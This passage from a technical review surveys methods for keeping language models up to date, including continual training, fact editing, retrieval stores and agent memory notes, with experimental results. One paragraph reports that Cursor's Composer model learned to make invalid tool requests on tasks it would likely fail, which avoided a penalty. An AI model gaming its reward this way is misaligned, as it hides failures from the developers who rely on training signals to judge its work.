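Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of serious forgetting mainly to overlap between the web crawls they used. Only 30–40% of the addresses in these crawls were new. The rest were pages that had been crawled before, some of which had changed. The collection removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so training on newer crawls also repeats a good deal of old text.

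The results of repeated updating fit with this. The researchers split the later text into three six-month periods and trained Llama-3.2-3B on them in order. Its score on questions from 2020 to 2023 was 0.536 before the updates and 0.535 after all three. On questions from the first half of 2025, it scored 0.589, almost the same as the 0.591 from training on everything at once. However, the researchers did not measure the effect of the repeated pages separately, because they consider it infeasible to build a collection with no old material.

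Accidental replay helps a model remember stable facts, such as the capital of France, but it can also reinforce outdated ones. A 2024 page that names Chriss as PayPal's chief executive can appear in a 2026 crawl, and nothing in the training process marks it as out of date.

### Changed and stable facts on Wikipedia

Daily Oracle mostly covers news events, many of which don't replace an earlier answer. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests replacement more directly. It uses copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and the first days of December, January and February. For each of the three intervals between copies, the researchers took 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing, along with 50 facts that stayed the same throughout. They applied eight methods to Qwen3-8B.

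| Methods | How the update works |
|---|---|
| GEPA, ACE | Rewrite the instructions or notes in the prompt and leave the weights alone |
| SFT, SDFT | Train on the right answers; SDFT also pulls the model toward its previous version |
| GRPO, SDPO | Let the model write several answers and train it to favor the better ones |
| Cartridges, In-place TTT | Attach a compressed version of the articles, or adjust some weights temporarily for each input |

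The prompt-based methods improved most on changed facts. GEPA reached 0.24 on these in the last interval, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Among the methods that train the weights, GRPO did best, with an average improvement of 1.6 percentage points and a peak of 6.2, which is only about three facts on a test of 50.

Much of the apparent damage to stable facts came from flaws in the test. Many Wikipedia edits only change formatting or reorder a list, and the first scoring method gave no credit for partly correct answers. In a cleaned version of the test, SDFT's score on stable facts stayed flat and SDPO's fell only slightly. SFT and SDFT still failed to learn the changed facts, while GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on them in the last interval, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

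Even these differences are hard to interpret. Training lasted only about 16 steps per interval, which may be why the model learned nothing from plain SFT. If the 50 test facts were separate from the 500 training facts, as is usual, the models were not trained on the answers they had to give. Their scores would then reflect a general improvement at this kind of question more than the replacement of particular facts.

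### Anchors and rewards

It is still easy to see why a method that holds a model close to its earlier version would resist a correction. Suppose a simplified training loss rewards the new answer but also penalizes any difference from the old model's probabilities:

−log p(Lores) + λ × KL(p_old ‖ p)

KL measures how far the new probabilities p are from the old ones, and λ sets the strength of this anchor. If q is the old model's probability for "Lores", the loss is lowest at

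p(Lores) = (1 + λq) / (1 + λ)

With q = 0.02 and λ = 4, the model can reach at most 0.22, however long it trains. If the old model reads PayPal's press release first, q might be 0.95, which would raise the maximum to 0.96. This may be why distillation worked well for Gao and colleagues but not in the SDFT experiment here. They put a story about the change in the earlier copy's prompt, whereas this version of SDFT used the previous model without one.

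GRPO has no such old answer to imitate. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and the software scores each one and calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of the eight answers name Lores and receive a reward of 1, their advantage is +1.73 and the other six have an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. Hou and colleagues note that methods that learn from a model's own answers also tend to cause less forgetting, because the model's behavior changes less. But if none of the eight answers is right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so reinforcement learning is a poor way to introduce a name that the model would never have suggested.

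The same calculation does harm when the rewards are unreliable. In another experiment with the same eight methods, Qwen3-8B read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. Share prices depend on much more than the report, so training often rewarded poorly reasoned predictions and failed to reward well-reasoned ones. GRPO's accuracy fell on both past and future years. SDFT's accuracy stayed near 50% on past years and rose to about 62% on future ones, though with 50 reports per year the rise could be luck. An anchor limits the effect of misleading rewards, but also that of true corrections. Reinforcement learning is better suited to changes backed by a regulatory filing than to changes inferred from users' reactions.

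### Why the studies disagree about forgetting

Öncel and colleagues trained their models on billions of words about many subjects, including many pages from before the cutoff. In the Wikipedia experiment, the trained weights were updated using only short lists of changed facts. Forgetting is more likely with this second approach because the training includes no stable facts to reinforce what should stay the same.

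The tests also measure different things. In Daily Oracle, a model has to recognize the right answer, and its score is an average over thousands of questions, so gains can offset losses. In the Wikipedia test, it has to produce a name or phrase from memory, and changed and stable facts are scored separately. A model could easily improve on Daily Oracle while losing some of the facts that the Wikipedia test checks. After the cleaning, the studies disagree less than they first appear to, since neither found large overall losses.

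Neither study tested dependent questions. Unlike an isolated edit, web text may state some consequences of a change, but it may not cover the ones an operator needs.

### How developers update models already in use

As of 2026, the leading developers mostly keep their models current by replacing them. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights behind an existing model ID, and each updated version gets a new ID. The surrounding software can still change, which occasionally causes small differences in behavior. Anthropic also puts some recent information, such as details of its current products, in the instructions its apps give the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to these instructions do not reach customers who use the models through the programming interface.

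Developers now replace their models frequently. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI from the start of the year to 22 September, or one every 19 days. In June Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would release a model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, as 财联社 reported in *马斯克：今年每月都发布一个全新大模型* (2026). A model is easier to hold to account when its weights are fixed, because a test result stays relevant for as long as the operator uses that version. With a new version, the operator has to run the tests again, and any edits to the old weights do not carry over.

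*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, can release new weights for its Composer model as often as every five hours. The system turns users' reactions into rewards, trains the model and checks for serious declines on a set of tests before release. The rewards concern how well the model writes code, and the company does not describe using them to correct facts. They might correct some facts indirectly, for example if users reject code that relies on a discontinued function.

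Cursor's experience also shows that a model can learn to exploit its rewards. The training process originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures. Because the weights can change several times a day, an operator would also need to record which version produced each test result. A correction confirmed in the morning may not hold for the version in use that afternoon.

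## Experiments on outdated documents and agent memories

In experiments, models nearly always followed a current document when they read one before answering, but they often gave up a right answer after reading an outdated one. Operators who add new documents therefore also have to deal with the old ones, including notes an assistant has written for itself.

### What refreshing a document store involves

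A refresh has four steps:

1. Detect the change, by watching a source such as a regulator's filings or by comparing each new document with the stored ones.
2. Add the new version with its source and the date from which it applies. The software also computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a passage is about.
3. Remove the old version, or mark it with the date on which it stopped being true. A marked version can still answer questions about the past.
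4. Rank by date as well as topic when a question arrives.

The last step matters because most retrieval software ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. "Who runs PayPal?" contains neither Chriss's name nor Lores's, so an old profile and a new contract match it about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. A similarity search over all stored versions ranked an outdated one first for 53.0% of the questions.

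### Revising stored facts when a document arrives

Most retrieval systems add new documents and leave the old ones alone. ERASE, a method from Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, revises the store each time a document arrives. The store consists of short statements, each with a history of the dates on which the system knew it to be true or false. ERASE works as follows:

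1. It retrieves the stored facts most similar to the new document.
2. A language model decides whether the document supports each fact, leaves it unaffected or contradicts it.
3. The system marks contradicted facts as false or, if the model can find a true version, rewrites them.
4. The model extracts new facts from the document, and the system adds them.

If the store lists Mary as working in a warehouse and an article reports that the warehouse fired her, the system marks the fact as false but keeps it. Rewriting a fact is riskier because the new statement replaces the old one and starts a new history. A store that rewrote "Chriss runs PayPal" as "Lores runs PayPal" might no longer show who ran the company in 2025. The dates in the history also come from the documents, so an advance announcement like PayPal's could cause the system to date the start of Lores's tenure too early.

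The researchers tested ERASE on simulated conversations and 1,149 news articles. The questions about the articles were multiple-choice, and every option had been correct at some time. When the text stated each change directly, ERASE was 7–13 percentage points more accurate than ordinary retrieval with the open model Mixtral 8x7B, and 6–10 points more accurate with Llama 3 8B. It had no clear advantage when a change had to be inferred, for example that Bob and Jane are no longer coworkers because Bob has moved to another company. Live web search avoids the need to maintain stored documents, but only for public information that someone else keeps current.

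The outcome also depends on which model revises the store. Murshed rebuilt ERASE from its description and ran it on 150 facts. When GLM-4.6 revised the store, a second model answered 98.0% of questions correctly from the results. With the smaller Qwen2.5 14B, the figure was 86.7%, and for 13.3% of the facts no version, old or new, appeared in the results. The smaller model had deleted facts about people and organizations that the new statement did not mention. An operator who lets a model edit the store should keep a copy of whatever it deletes.

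### When an outdated document replaces a right answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) reports the most detailed test of outdated documents. It collects 317 reversals, which are cases where official guidance or rules changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision in 2024, ending four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

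For each model, the researchers first found the questions it answered correctly without any document. They then asked these questions again with an outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate is the share of these questions that the model no longer answered correctly. The table gives rates for the medical questions, where each document was a single statement giving a year and the recommendation at that time.

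| Label on the document | Instruction to follow it | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 37.3% | 30.2% |
| "Most current" | No | 60.8% | 34.0% |
| Neutral | Yes | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| "Most current" | Yes | 76.5% | 66.0% |

Under neutral conditions, the rates outside medicine were 29–44% for Qwen and 15–17% for Llama. With both the "most current" label and the instruction, the rates varied more by subject than by model size. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate in medicine (91%) and the lowest in software (17%). Despite its strong medical knowledge, GPT-5.5, a newer model, abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. In law, it abandoned 12 of 46.

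The rates with the instruction partly measure obedience, because the prompt told the model to "follow the dated documentation" if it "conflicts with prior knowledge". An operator might well write such an instruction to stop a model from repeating outdated facts from its weights. The neutral rates better measure the model's own judgment, although real pages contain more clues than a single sentence, such as a notice that newer guidance exists.

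The same tendency makes current documents useful. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current medical recommendation with the instruction, six open models correctly answered at least 86 of the 87 questions, including almost all those they had got wrong on their own. The models needed the help, since all 12 in a separate comparison did worse on these recent reversals than on 33 older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% on the recent set and 100% on the older one. Making a model more skeptical of documents in general would therefore also make it less likely to accept the corrections its operator wants it to use.

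### Why a document needs an end date

To find out whether models take account of dates, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals with a clear date of change. They showed each model the same old document twice, once with an evaluation date before the change and once with a date after it. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same, and the model chose between the old answer and the new one. Their measure is

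gap = share of old answers before the change − share of old answers after it

The gap is 1 for a model that always switches at the right time and 0 for one that ignores the date.

| Model | Dates only | A sentence says when the document stopped applying | A small table says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
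| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The paper interprets the first column as a failure to use dates, but the task may have been impossible for a model that did not already know about the change. If a prompt contains a 2024 profile of Alex Chriss and today's date, the model can work out that the profile is two years old, but plenty of two-year-old facts are still true. It can't tell that the profile is outdated unless it knows that Chriss left in February 2026. The other columns are more useful to an operator because they show that a large model can apply an end date almost perfectly when the document store supplies it.

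The researchers then looked at how the end date affects the answer inside the two large models. They saved the internal state at the position of the evaluation date in the "before" prompt and inserted it into the "after" prompt. This shifted the preference between the two answers by 23.08 logits in Qwen and 7.82 in Llama, nearly all of the difference between the prompts. A shift of 7.82 logits multiplies the odds of the old answer by about 2,500. The same swap at the document's own date shifted the preference by 0.04 logits or less.

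Attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, accounted for most of the early effect. The same heads helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number was above a threshold. The models may therefore treat validity as a comparison between two values, which would explain why they do so well once they have the second value. This evidence comes from 20 items per model, chosen because the model already switched correctly on them.

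Recognizing an outdated document did not always stop a model from using it. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labeled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also labeled 39 of the 87 current ones that way. When told to follow the document, it still gave the outdated recommendation for 32 of the 53 questions it could answer correctly by itself. Filtering out expired documents before the model sees them is safer.

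### Ranking by date

Ahmed and colleagues also tested a ranking formula that favors newer documents:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × r + 0.1 × u

Here r runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and u is 1 if the document says it replaces earlier guidance. The collection held one current document and two outdated ones for each question.

With correct dates, the formula lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. The largest drop was from 64.0% to 54.0%, for Qwen in law, and the rate stayed above 50% in all four cases. One reason may be that r depends on the whole collection. If its documents date from 1990 to 2026, a document from 2026 gains only 0.04 points over one from 2023, and a slightly closer match in wording can outweigh that. Years are also too coarse for some changes. PayPal had three chief executives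 in 2026, and the formula would give the same r to 2026 documents about each of them.

When the documents had no dates, the effect ranged from a 4.0-point improvement to a 1.1-point decline, and none of the changes were statistically significant. When the dates were wrong, the formula never selected the current document in any of the four subjects. An operator who ranks documents by date therefore has to check the dates as carefully as the text.

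### When old and new versions reach the model together

Even when retrieval ranks the current version above the outdated one, the model may still read both. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy, using 74 questions about invented changes. Each prompt contained four numbered statements and an explanation that higher numbers meant newer statements. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B answered every question correctly when given the current statement and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. All 50 errors across the two models repeated the old value.

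Many of the old values in this test were true in the real world, while the updates were invented. For example, one update changed the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd. The models may have relied on what they learned in training, so the drop could be smaller for real corrections.

Murshed used real changes from Wikidata for 2010 to 2020 and found that the usual retrieval score, the share of questions for which the first result is current, can rank systems in the wrong order. The table compares this score with the answers that two models gave after reading the top five results.

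| How the system stores and ranks facts | Current version first | Old and new both in top five | Right answers, Qwen2.5 14B | Right answers, GLM-4.6 | Qwen2.5 14B, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, ranks by similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% |
| Same, but puts the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% |
| Keeps everything, finds the subject by name, newest first | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% |
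| Same, but keeps only the latest version | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% |

The last two systems returned the same first result for every question, so the usual score is the same for both. Yet Qwen's accuracy differed by 65.6 points between them, which only the second to fifth results could have caused. Qwen may have treated the last statement it read as the most recent. Reversing the order of the results turned the 22.9-point loss from the second system into a 13.9-point gain over the first.

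Adding the year of each statement to the prompt may be a simple remedy. The final column shows that Qwen then did equally well with both systems. Dates alone helped little in the earlier finding, but here the newer statement was in the prompt, so the model only had to pick the later year. An operator who needs the history can keep the old versions, as long as every statement reaches the model with a reliable date.

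### Recognizing two versions of the same fact

A system that keeps only the latest version has to recognize that two statements concern the same fact. In the table, every statement gave the subject's full name. Murshed then shortened the name in later statements, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". With this change, the share of questions for which a system that looked for exact full names put the current version first fell from 97.2% to 16.9%. Matching spelling more loosely in both the statements and the question kept the figure at 83.1%. For PayPal, an operator might list "PayPal Holdings, Inc." and the stock symbol as aliases in advance.

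Murshed tested three agent-memory products on 150 of the facts and found that they handled replacement differently. Graphiti correctly marked most replaced facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. When the search used them, the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. One release of Mem0 compared each new memory with the old ones and updated them, but a later release did not. When GLM-4.6 ran LangMem, it combined old and new values into a chronology, from which Qwen answered only 61.3% of questions correctly. These are small tests of particular versions, but they are a good reason to repeat the checks after every software update.

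### Noticing a change that nobody announced

Official documents usually state a change outright, but people talking to an assistant often don't. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which something a user says makes an earlier memory outdated without mentioning it. In the simpler half, the remark and the memory concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one thing makes a memory about another outdated. For example, when a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes.

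Each scenario has three questions:

- Noticing: does the user still commute by bicycle?
- Resisting a false premise: since the user rides every day, can the assistant write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Applying the update: can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same thing, and the second is for changes with indirect consequences. The last two systems are memory software running on GPT-4o mini, which scored 8.7% overall without the software.

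| System | Noticing | Resisting | Applying | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The models performed worst when the question assumed the old fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified outdated memories when asked directly, but accepted the mistake when a user made it. Asking only "Who runs PayPal?" would not reveal this problem, so testers should also request a letter "to PayPal's chief executive, Alex Chriss", who no longer holds that job.

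In LightMem's records, the search found the new information for 77.5% of the noticing questions, but an old memory came first in 88.2% of searches. The system had a better opportunity to update the outdated memory earlier, when the new information arrived. Its three closest matches then included the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those memories for an update.

Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, makes that decision when new information arrives. A model compares the information with existing notes, including those on related parts of the user's life, and keeps, replaces or retires each note. If the old value is wrong but the new one is unknown, it records that. This approach greatly improved resistance to false premises. But CUPMem was worse at applying updates than Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory software, perhaps because CUPMem ran on GPT-4o mini, a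 much weaker model.

Some of the expected inferences are debatable. Someone who rents an apartment in Portland may still have a home in Seattle, and a broken leg heals. In such cases a good assistant might ask the user, or mark the old note as doubtful, before replacing it.

### Updates that never reach the notes

An assistant that keeps short notes can also lose an update altogether. In *Supersede* (Patel, 2026), models read conversations one session at a time and rewrote a note of at most 300 characters after each session. They then used only the note to answer 78 questions about facts that had changed. GPT-5.4 got 77% right, compared with 92% when it could read the full conversations. GPT-4.1 mini got 63% right with the note and 82% with the full conversations.

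Longer histories made this much worse. On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two sessions to 48. Enlarging the note in proportion, to about 7,150 characters, left accuracy at 28%. The larger note changed every answer, but it corrected four wrong answers and made four correct ones wrong. With so few questions, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

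Many of the errors came from missing information rather than outdated information. When asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. The experiment included only questions about changed facts, so it doesn't show that notes lose updates more readily than other details. Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, with rewards for giving the current value. In a single training run, its correct answers rose from 7 to 13 out of 78, which is encouraging but still only 16.7%.

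### Following a change from note to note

Notes often depend on one another, so correcting one may leave others that rest on the old value. PACMI, a system from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, follows these links, much as the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s did. In the paper's example, an assistant planning a trip learns that Hotel X is sold out on 10 January. Its earlier notes might read as follows:

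| Note | Link to the previous note | Status after the news |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hotel X has rooms on 10 January | – | Superseded |
| 2. Hotel X is the best choice for the trip | Note 1 supports it | Needs verification |
| 3. The itinerary starts from Hotel X | It uses note 2 | Historical only |

A model first classifies the news as replacing note 1. Ordinary software then follows the links, marking the next note "needs verification" if the link is "supports" and "historical only" if it is "used by". A note about another hotel stays active, even if its wording is very similar, because no link leads to it.

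PACMI keeps every note and uses its status to adjust its ranking. For a question about the present, it adds 0.12 to the similarity score of an active note and 0.04 to one that needs verification. It subtracts 0.10 from a historical note and 0.22 from a superseded one. New evidence gets another 0.06. Suppose note 1 has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and the news has 0.75. Leaving aside two smaller bonuses, note 1 scores 0.58 and the news scores 0.93. For a question about the past, active notes gain only 0.04 and superseded ones 0.12, so note 1 ranks first with 0.92, against 0.85 for the news.

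On 300 questions, PACMI made three errors and the best of five other methods made 29. Most of this advantage came from a separate check for the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact. Without that check, PACMI got 50 of them wrong. Turning off the links between notes raised the total errors from three to 11, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six earlier notes, and the model was usually given five items, including the news, so it could often work out the consequences without the links. The links might matter more in a store with thousands of notes.

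The links were also easier to use in the test than they would be in practice, because the researchers supplied them. A deployed assistant would have to record them as it wrote its notes. Every linked note was outdated, so the test could not show whether PACMI retires too much. For example, if Hotel X were still the best choice for another date, note 2 might need only a small change.

In the same experiments, another method had a model overwrite outdated notes. This erased earlier facts, and the method answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. For example, after the model changed a user's profession in its notes from accountant to data scientist, it could no longer identify the previous one.

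### Corrections that an agent never reads

A memory note can link to its source record, which may carry a correction, but the link helps only if the agent opens it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six notes about a business and let them check the sources of two. One note said that a targeted discount had lost customers and should not be used again. A newer record had withdrawn that ban, and an agent that opened the note's source would see the withdrawal.

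Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the note in only 20.1% of cases in the main run, less often than if they had picked two items to check at random. When the researcher removed the warning from the note, they checked it in 66.9% of cases. The firm warning seems to have made the matter look settled. The agents followed the outdated ban in 77.3% of the cases where a newer record had withdrawn it. The rate was 74.7% in both a repeat run and a second business scenario.

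Agents that read the correction nearly always made the decision supported by the current record. In the main run, they made that decision in all 32 cases where they chose to check the note, and in 2 of the 118 where they didn't. When the software used one of the two checks on this note, the number of such decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models showed the same pattern.

Agents checked the note in 17.0% of cases with a budget of two checks and in 88.7% with a budget of four. Adding the date of the latest source record to every note had no clear effect. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told agents to prefer notes stating a limit on one of the options did have an effect. In a set with three such notes, it raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 to 150 out of 150. That advice suited these scenarios because the outdated ban always concerned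 the most tempting option. An outdated price or contact name would need a different rule, so software that alerts the agent whenever a linked source changes would probably be more reliable.

Researchers have studied the later stages of managing memory much less than storing and retrieving information. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory, some under more than one stage. Retrieval featured in 269 works and writing in 200, but auditing in only 88, forgetting in 66 and rollback in 27, even though the team had searched specifically for work on the later stages. They say that researchers have studied how to revise memories, but not how to propagate a revision. None of the works on rollback reported how often a system recovered after its memory was corrupted, or what resources recovery required.

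## Direct comparisons of editing, retrieval and further training

When researchers tested several remedies on the same facts and questions, retrieval usually gave the most correct answers, and most weight edits stopped working as updates accumulated. The size of retrieval's lead depends a good deal on test design.

### Half a million facts from Wikidata

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They built a test set, WikiBigEdit, by comparing successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024. Software picked out new or changed facts, and a language model turned each one into a question and answer, which gave 506,035 pairs in eight batches. They also included rephrased questions, the same questions in the voice of a pirate or a detective, questions about related facts that should stay the same,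 and questions that chain two updated facts.

Some of the pairs don't reflect a change in the world. One is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, a medieval Persian mathematician and poet. Such a question tests whether a model can absorb an obscure fact rather than replace an outdated one.

The researchers updated five models with seven or eight billion parameters. The methods differed mainly in how long they kept working:

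- ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates.
- WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to that of the unedited model.
- LoRA worked well for about 100,000 updates, then declined to the starting level or below it.
- LoRA with merging, which blends the old and new versions of the trained addition after each batch, started more slowly. It overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates and forgot very little.
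- Retrieval answered nearly all the updated questions correctly through all eight batches.

The last result is unsurprising because the store contained the test questions and their answers. Retrieval scored 78.6% on rephrased questions and 66.2% on the pirate-style versions. On rephrased questions from earlier batches, its accuracy fell as the store grew, because there were more irrelevant entries that could take one of the two places in the prompt. To an operator, this would look like forgetting, although the model's weights had not changed.

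On questions that require combining two facts, retrieval did barely better than the original models. For example, the question "Who makes the product that the podcast is named after?" doesn't contain the word "iPod", so a search based on its wording can easily miss the fact that Apple makes the iPod. The search found both facts for only 10% of the two-fact questions, and even then the models struggled to combine them.

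### Questions tied to dates

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, also tested whether an updated system still knows the past. They collected 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, such as changes of chief executive and sports coach. One series follows the title of world's richest person as it passed between Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison. The questions fall into these groups:

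- Past: 111 questions about events before 2024.
- One date: 513 questions, such as who was the richest person on 20 August 2025.
- Several dates: 218 questions, such as who held the title at any point in 2024.
- Several subjects: 59 questions that combine facts about different people or companies.

The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that exactly matched the reference answer. In the second-to-last row, the model could search up to three times. Chronos is the researchers' own retrieval system.

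| Method | Past | One date | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.95 | 11.31 | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| ROME | 10.81 | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 25.23 | 7.99 | 1.38 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 46.85 | 11.11 | 1.83 | 1.69 |
| LoRA | 35.14 | 71.15 | 4.13 | 10.17 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.81 | 80.31 | 39.91 | 16.95 |
| Retrieval with repeated searches | 6.31 | 64.52 | 47.25 | 32.20 |
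| Chronos | 50.45 | 92.40 | 63.76 | 61.02 |

With LoRA, the model learned most of the individual facts but could rarely combine them. Exact matching exaggerates this failure a little, because a model that named two of the three people who held the title in 2024 got no credit. But plain retrieval scored almost ten times as high under the same rule.

The model edited with WISE named Musk as the richest person on all five dates in one series. Liu and colleagues attribute this to later edits overwriting earlier ones. But its scores are within one percentage point of the unedited model's in every column, so the edits may never have taken effect.

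Plain retrieval cut the number of right answers about the past from 51 to 12 out of 111, probably because the prompt told the model to answer "using ONLY the retrieved factual statements", although the store contained nothing from before 2024. A model following that instruction could not name the richest person in March 2014, even if it could have done so without retrieval. The drop is therefore weak evidence against retrieval, but a good reason to avoid that instruction.

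### How Chronos combines old and new facts

Chronos answers a question in six steps:

1. The model lists the names in the question and the period it concerns.
2. For each name, the system searches the store and ranks the results by topic and date.
3. It sorts the best results into a timeline.
4. The model adds relevant events from that period that it remembers from training.
5. The model adds a missing fact or requests another search. The system then links all the events that involve the same person or company.
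6. The model answers from the timeline and these linked histories.

One question was which company's rising share price made Musk lose the title of world's richest person on 10 September 2025. The search showed that Ellison took the title that day and that Oracle's shares had reached $328. In step 5, the model connected these facts by adding that Ellison co-founded Oracle.

The ranking formula in step 2 is

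score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × exp(−d/180)

where d is the number of days between the fact's date and the period in the question, or 0 if the date falls within the period. Because each fact has only a start date, the formula can favor the wrong person. Suppose someone asks who ran PayPal on 1 June 2025. Alex Chriss had started 613 days earlier, so his appointment earns only 0.01 points for its date. Jamie Miller's, 246 days later, earns 0.06, and Enrique Lores's, 273 days later, earns 0.05. If all three match the question equally well, the right answer ranks last. The timeline would still include Chriss here, because the system retrieves four facts, but with more successors he could drop out. A validity period for each fact would avoid the problem.

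Step 4 accounts for almost all the recovery on questions about the past. When Liu and colleagues removed it from the GPT-4o version, accuracy on those questions fell from 63.96% to 6.31%, while scores on recent facts rose by one or two points. A much simpler system that let the model use its own knowledge when the search found nothing relevant might do nearly as well on questions about the past.

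### Checking whether a stored fact is relevant

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, tested a system of that kind, called selective contextual reasoning (SCR). It stores each new fact as a sentence. A search finds the few facts closest to the question, and the language model chooses the one that best answers it, or none if none is relevant. The model then answers with the chosen fact in the prompt, or from what it learned in training if it chose none.

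The check matters most when a question shares its subject with a correction. One test edit made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. A question about his mother resembles that edit closely enough for a search to retrieve it, and the model then has to identify the edit as irrelevant to the question.

The researchers compared SCR with ten editing methods. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B after 1,301 ZsRE updates applied one at a time. Locality here is the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct.

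| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 3% | 3% | 100% | 8% |
| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GRACE | 97% | 4% | 100% | 8% |
| AlphaEdit | 77% | 65% | 76% | 14% |
| SCR | 79% | 67% | 99% | 41% |

AlphaEdit nearly equaled SCR on the edited questions and their rephrasings. SCR did better on unrelated and dependent questions, though it still missed more than half of the dependent ones. The gap was wider on a second set of 839 invented facts, where AlphaEdit's reliability was 59% and SCR's was 92%.

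### Single edits and long sequences

He, Song and Sun also took part in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, which used SCR as the retrieval baseline, so the two studies aren't independent. The later study covered more models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and used another language model to judge the answers. That model's judgments agreed with people's in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

The next table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer to the edited ZsRE questions as the number of updates grew.

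| Updates | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 83% | 97% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% | 85% |
| Whole set | 0% | 0% | 69% | 84% |

Retrieval also lost accuracy, but it never collapsed. AlphaEdit did far better than the older editors on this model. But on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, it scored close to zero after the full sequence at both settings tried, so an operator can't assume its results carry over to another model.

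For a single correction, editing sometimes did better than retrieval. On Qwen3-14B, the editing method ROME gave the new answer to 68% of the edited questions, compared with 49% for the retrieval method SCR. SCR did better on rephrasings (58% against 45%) and dependent questions (35% against 5%).

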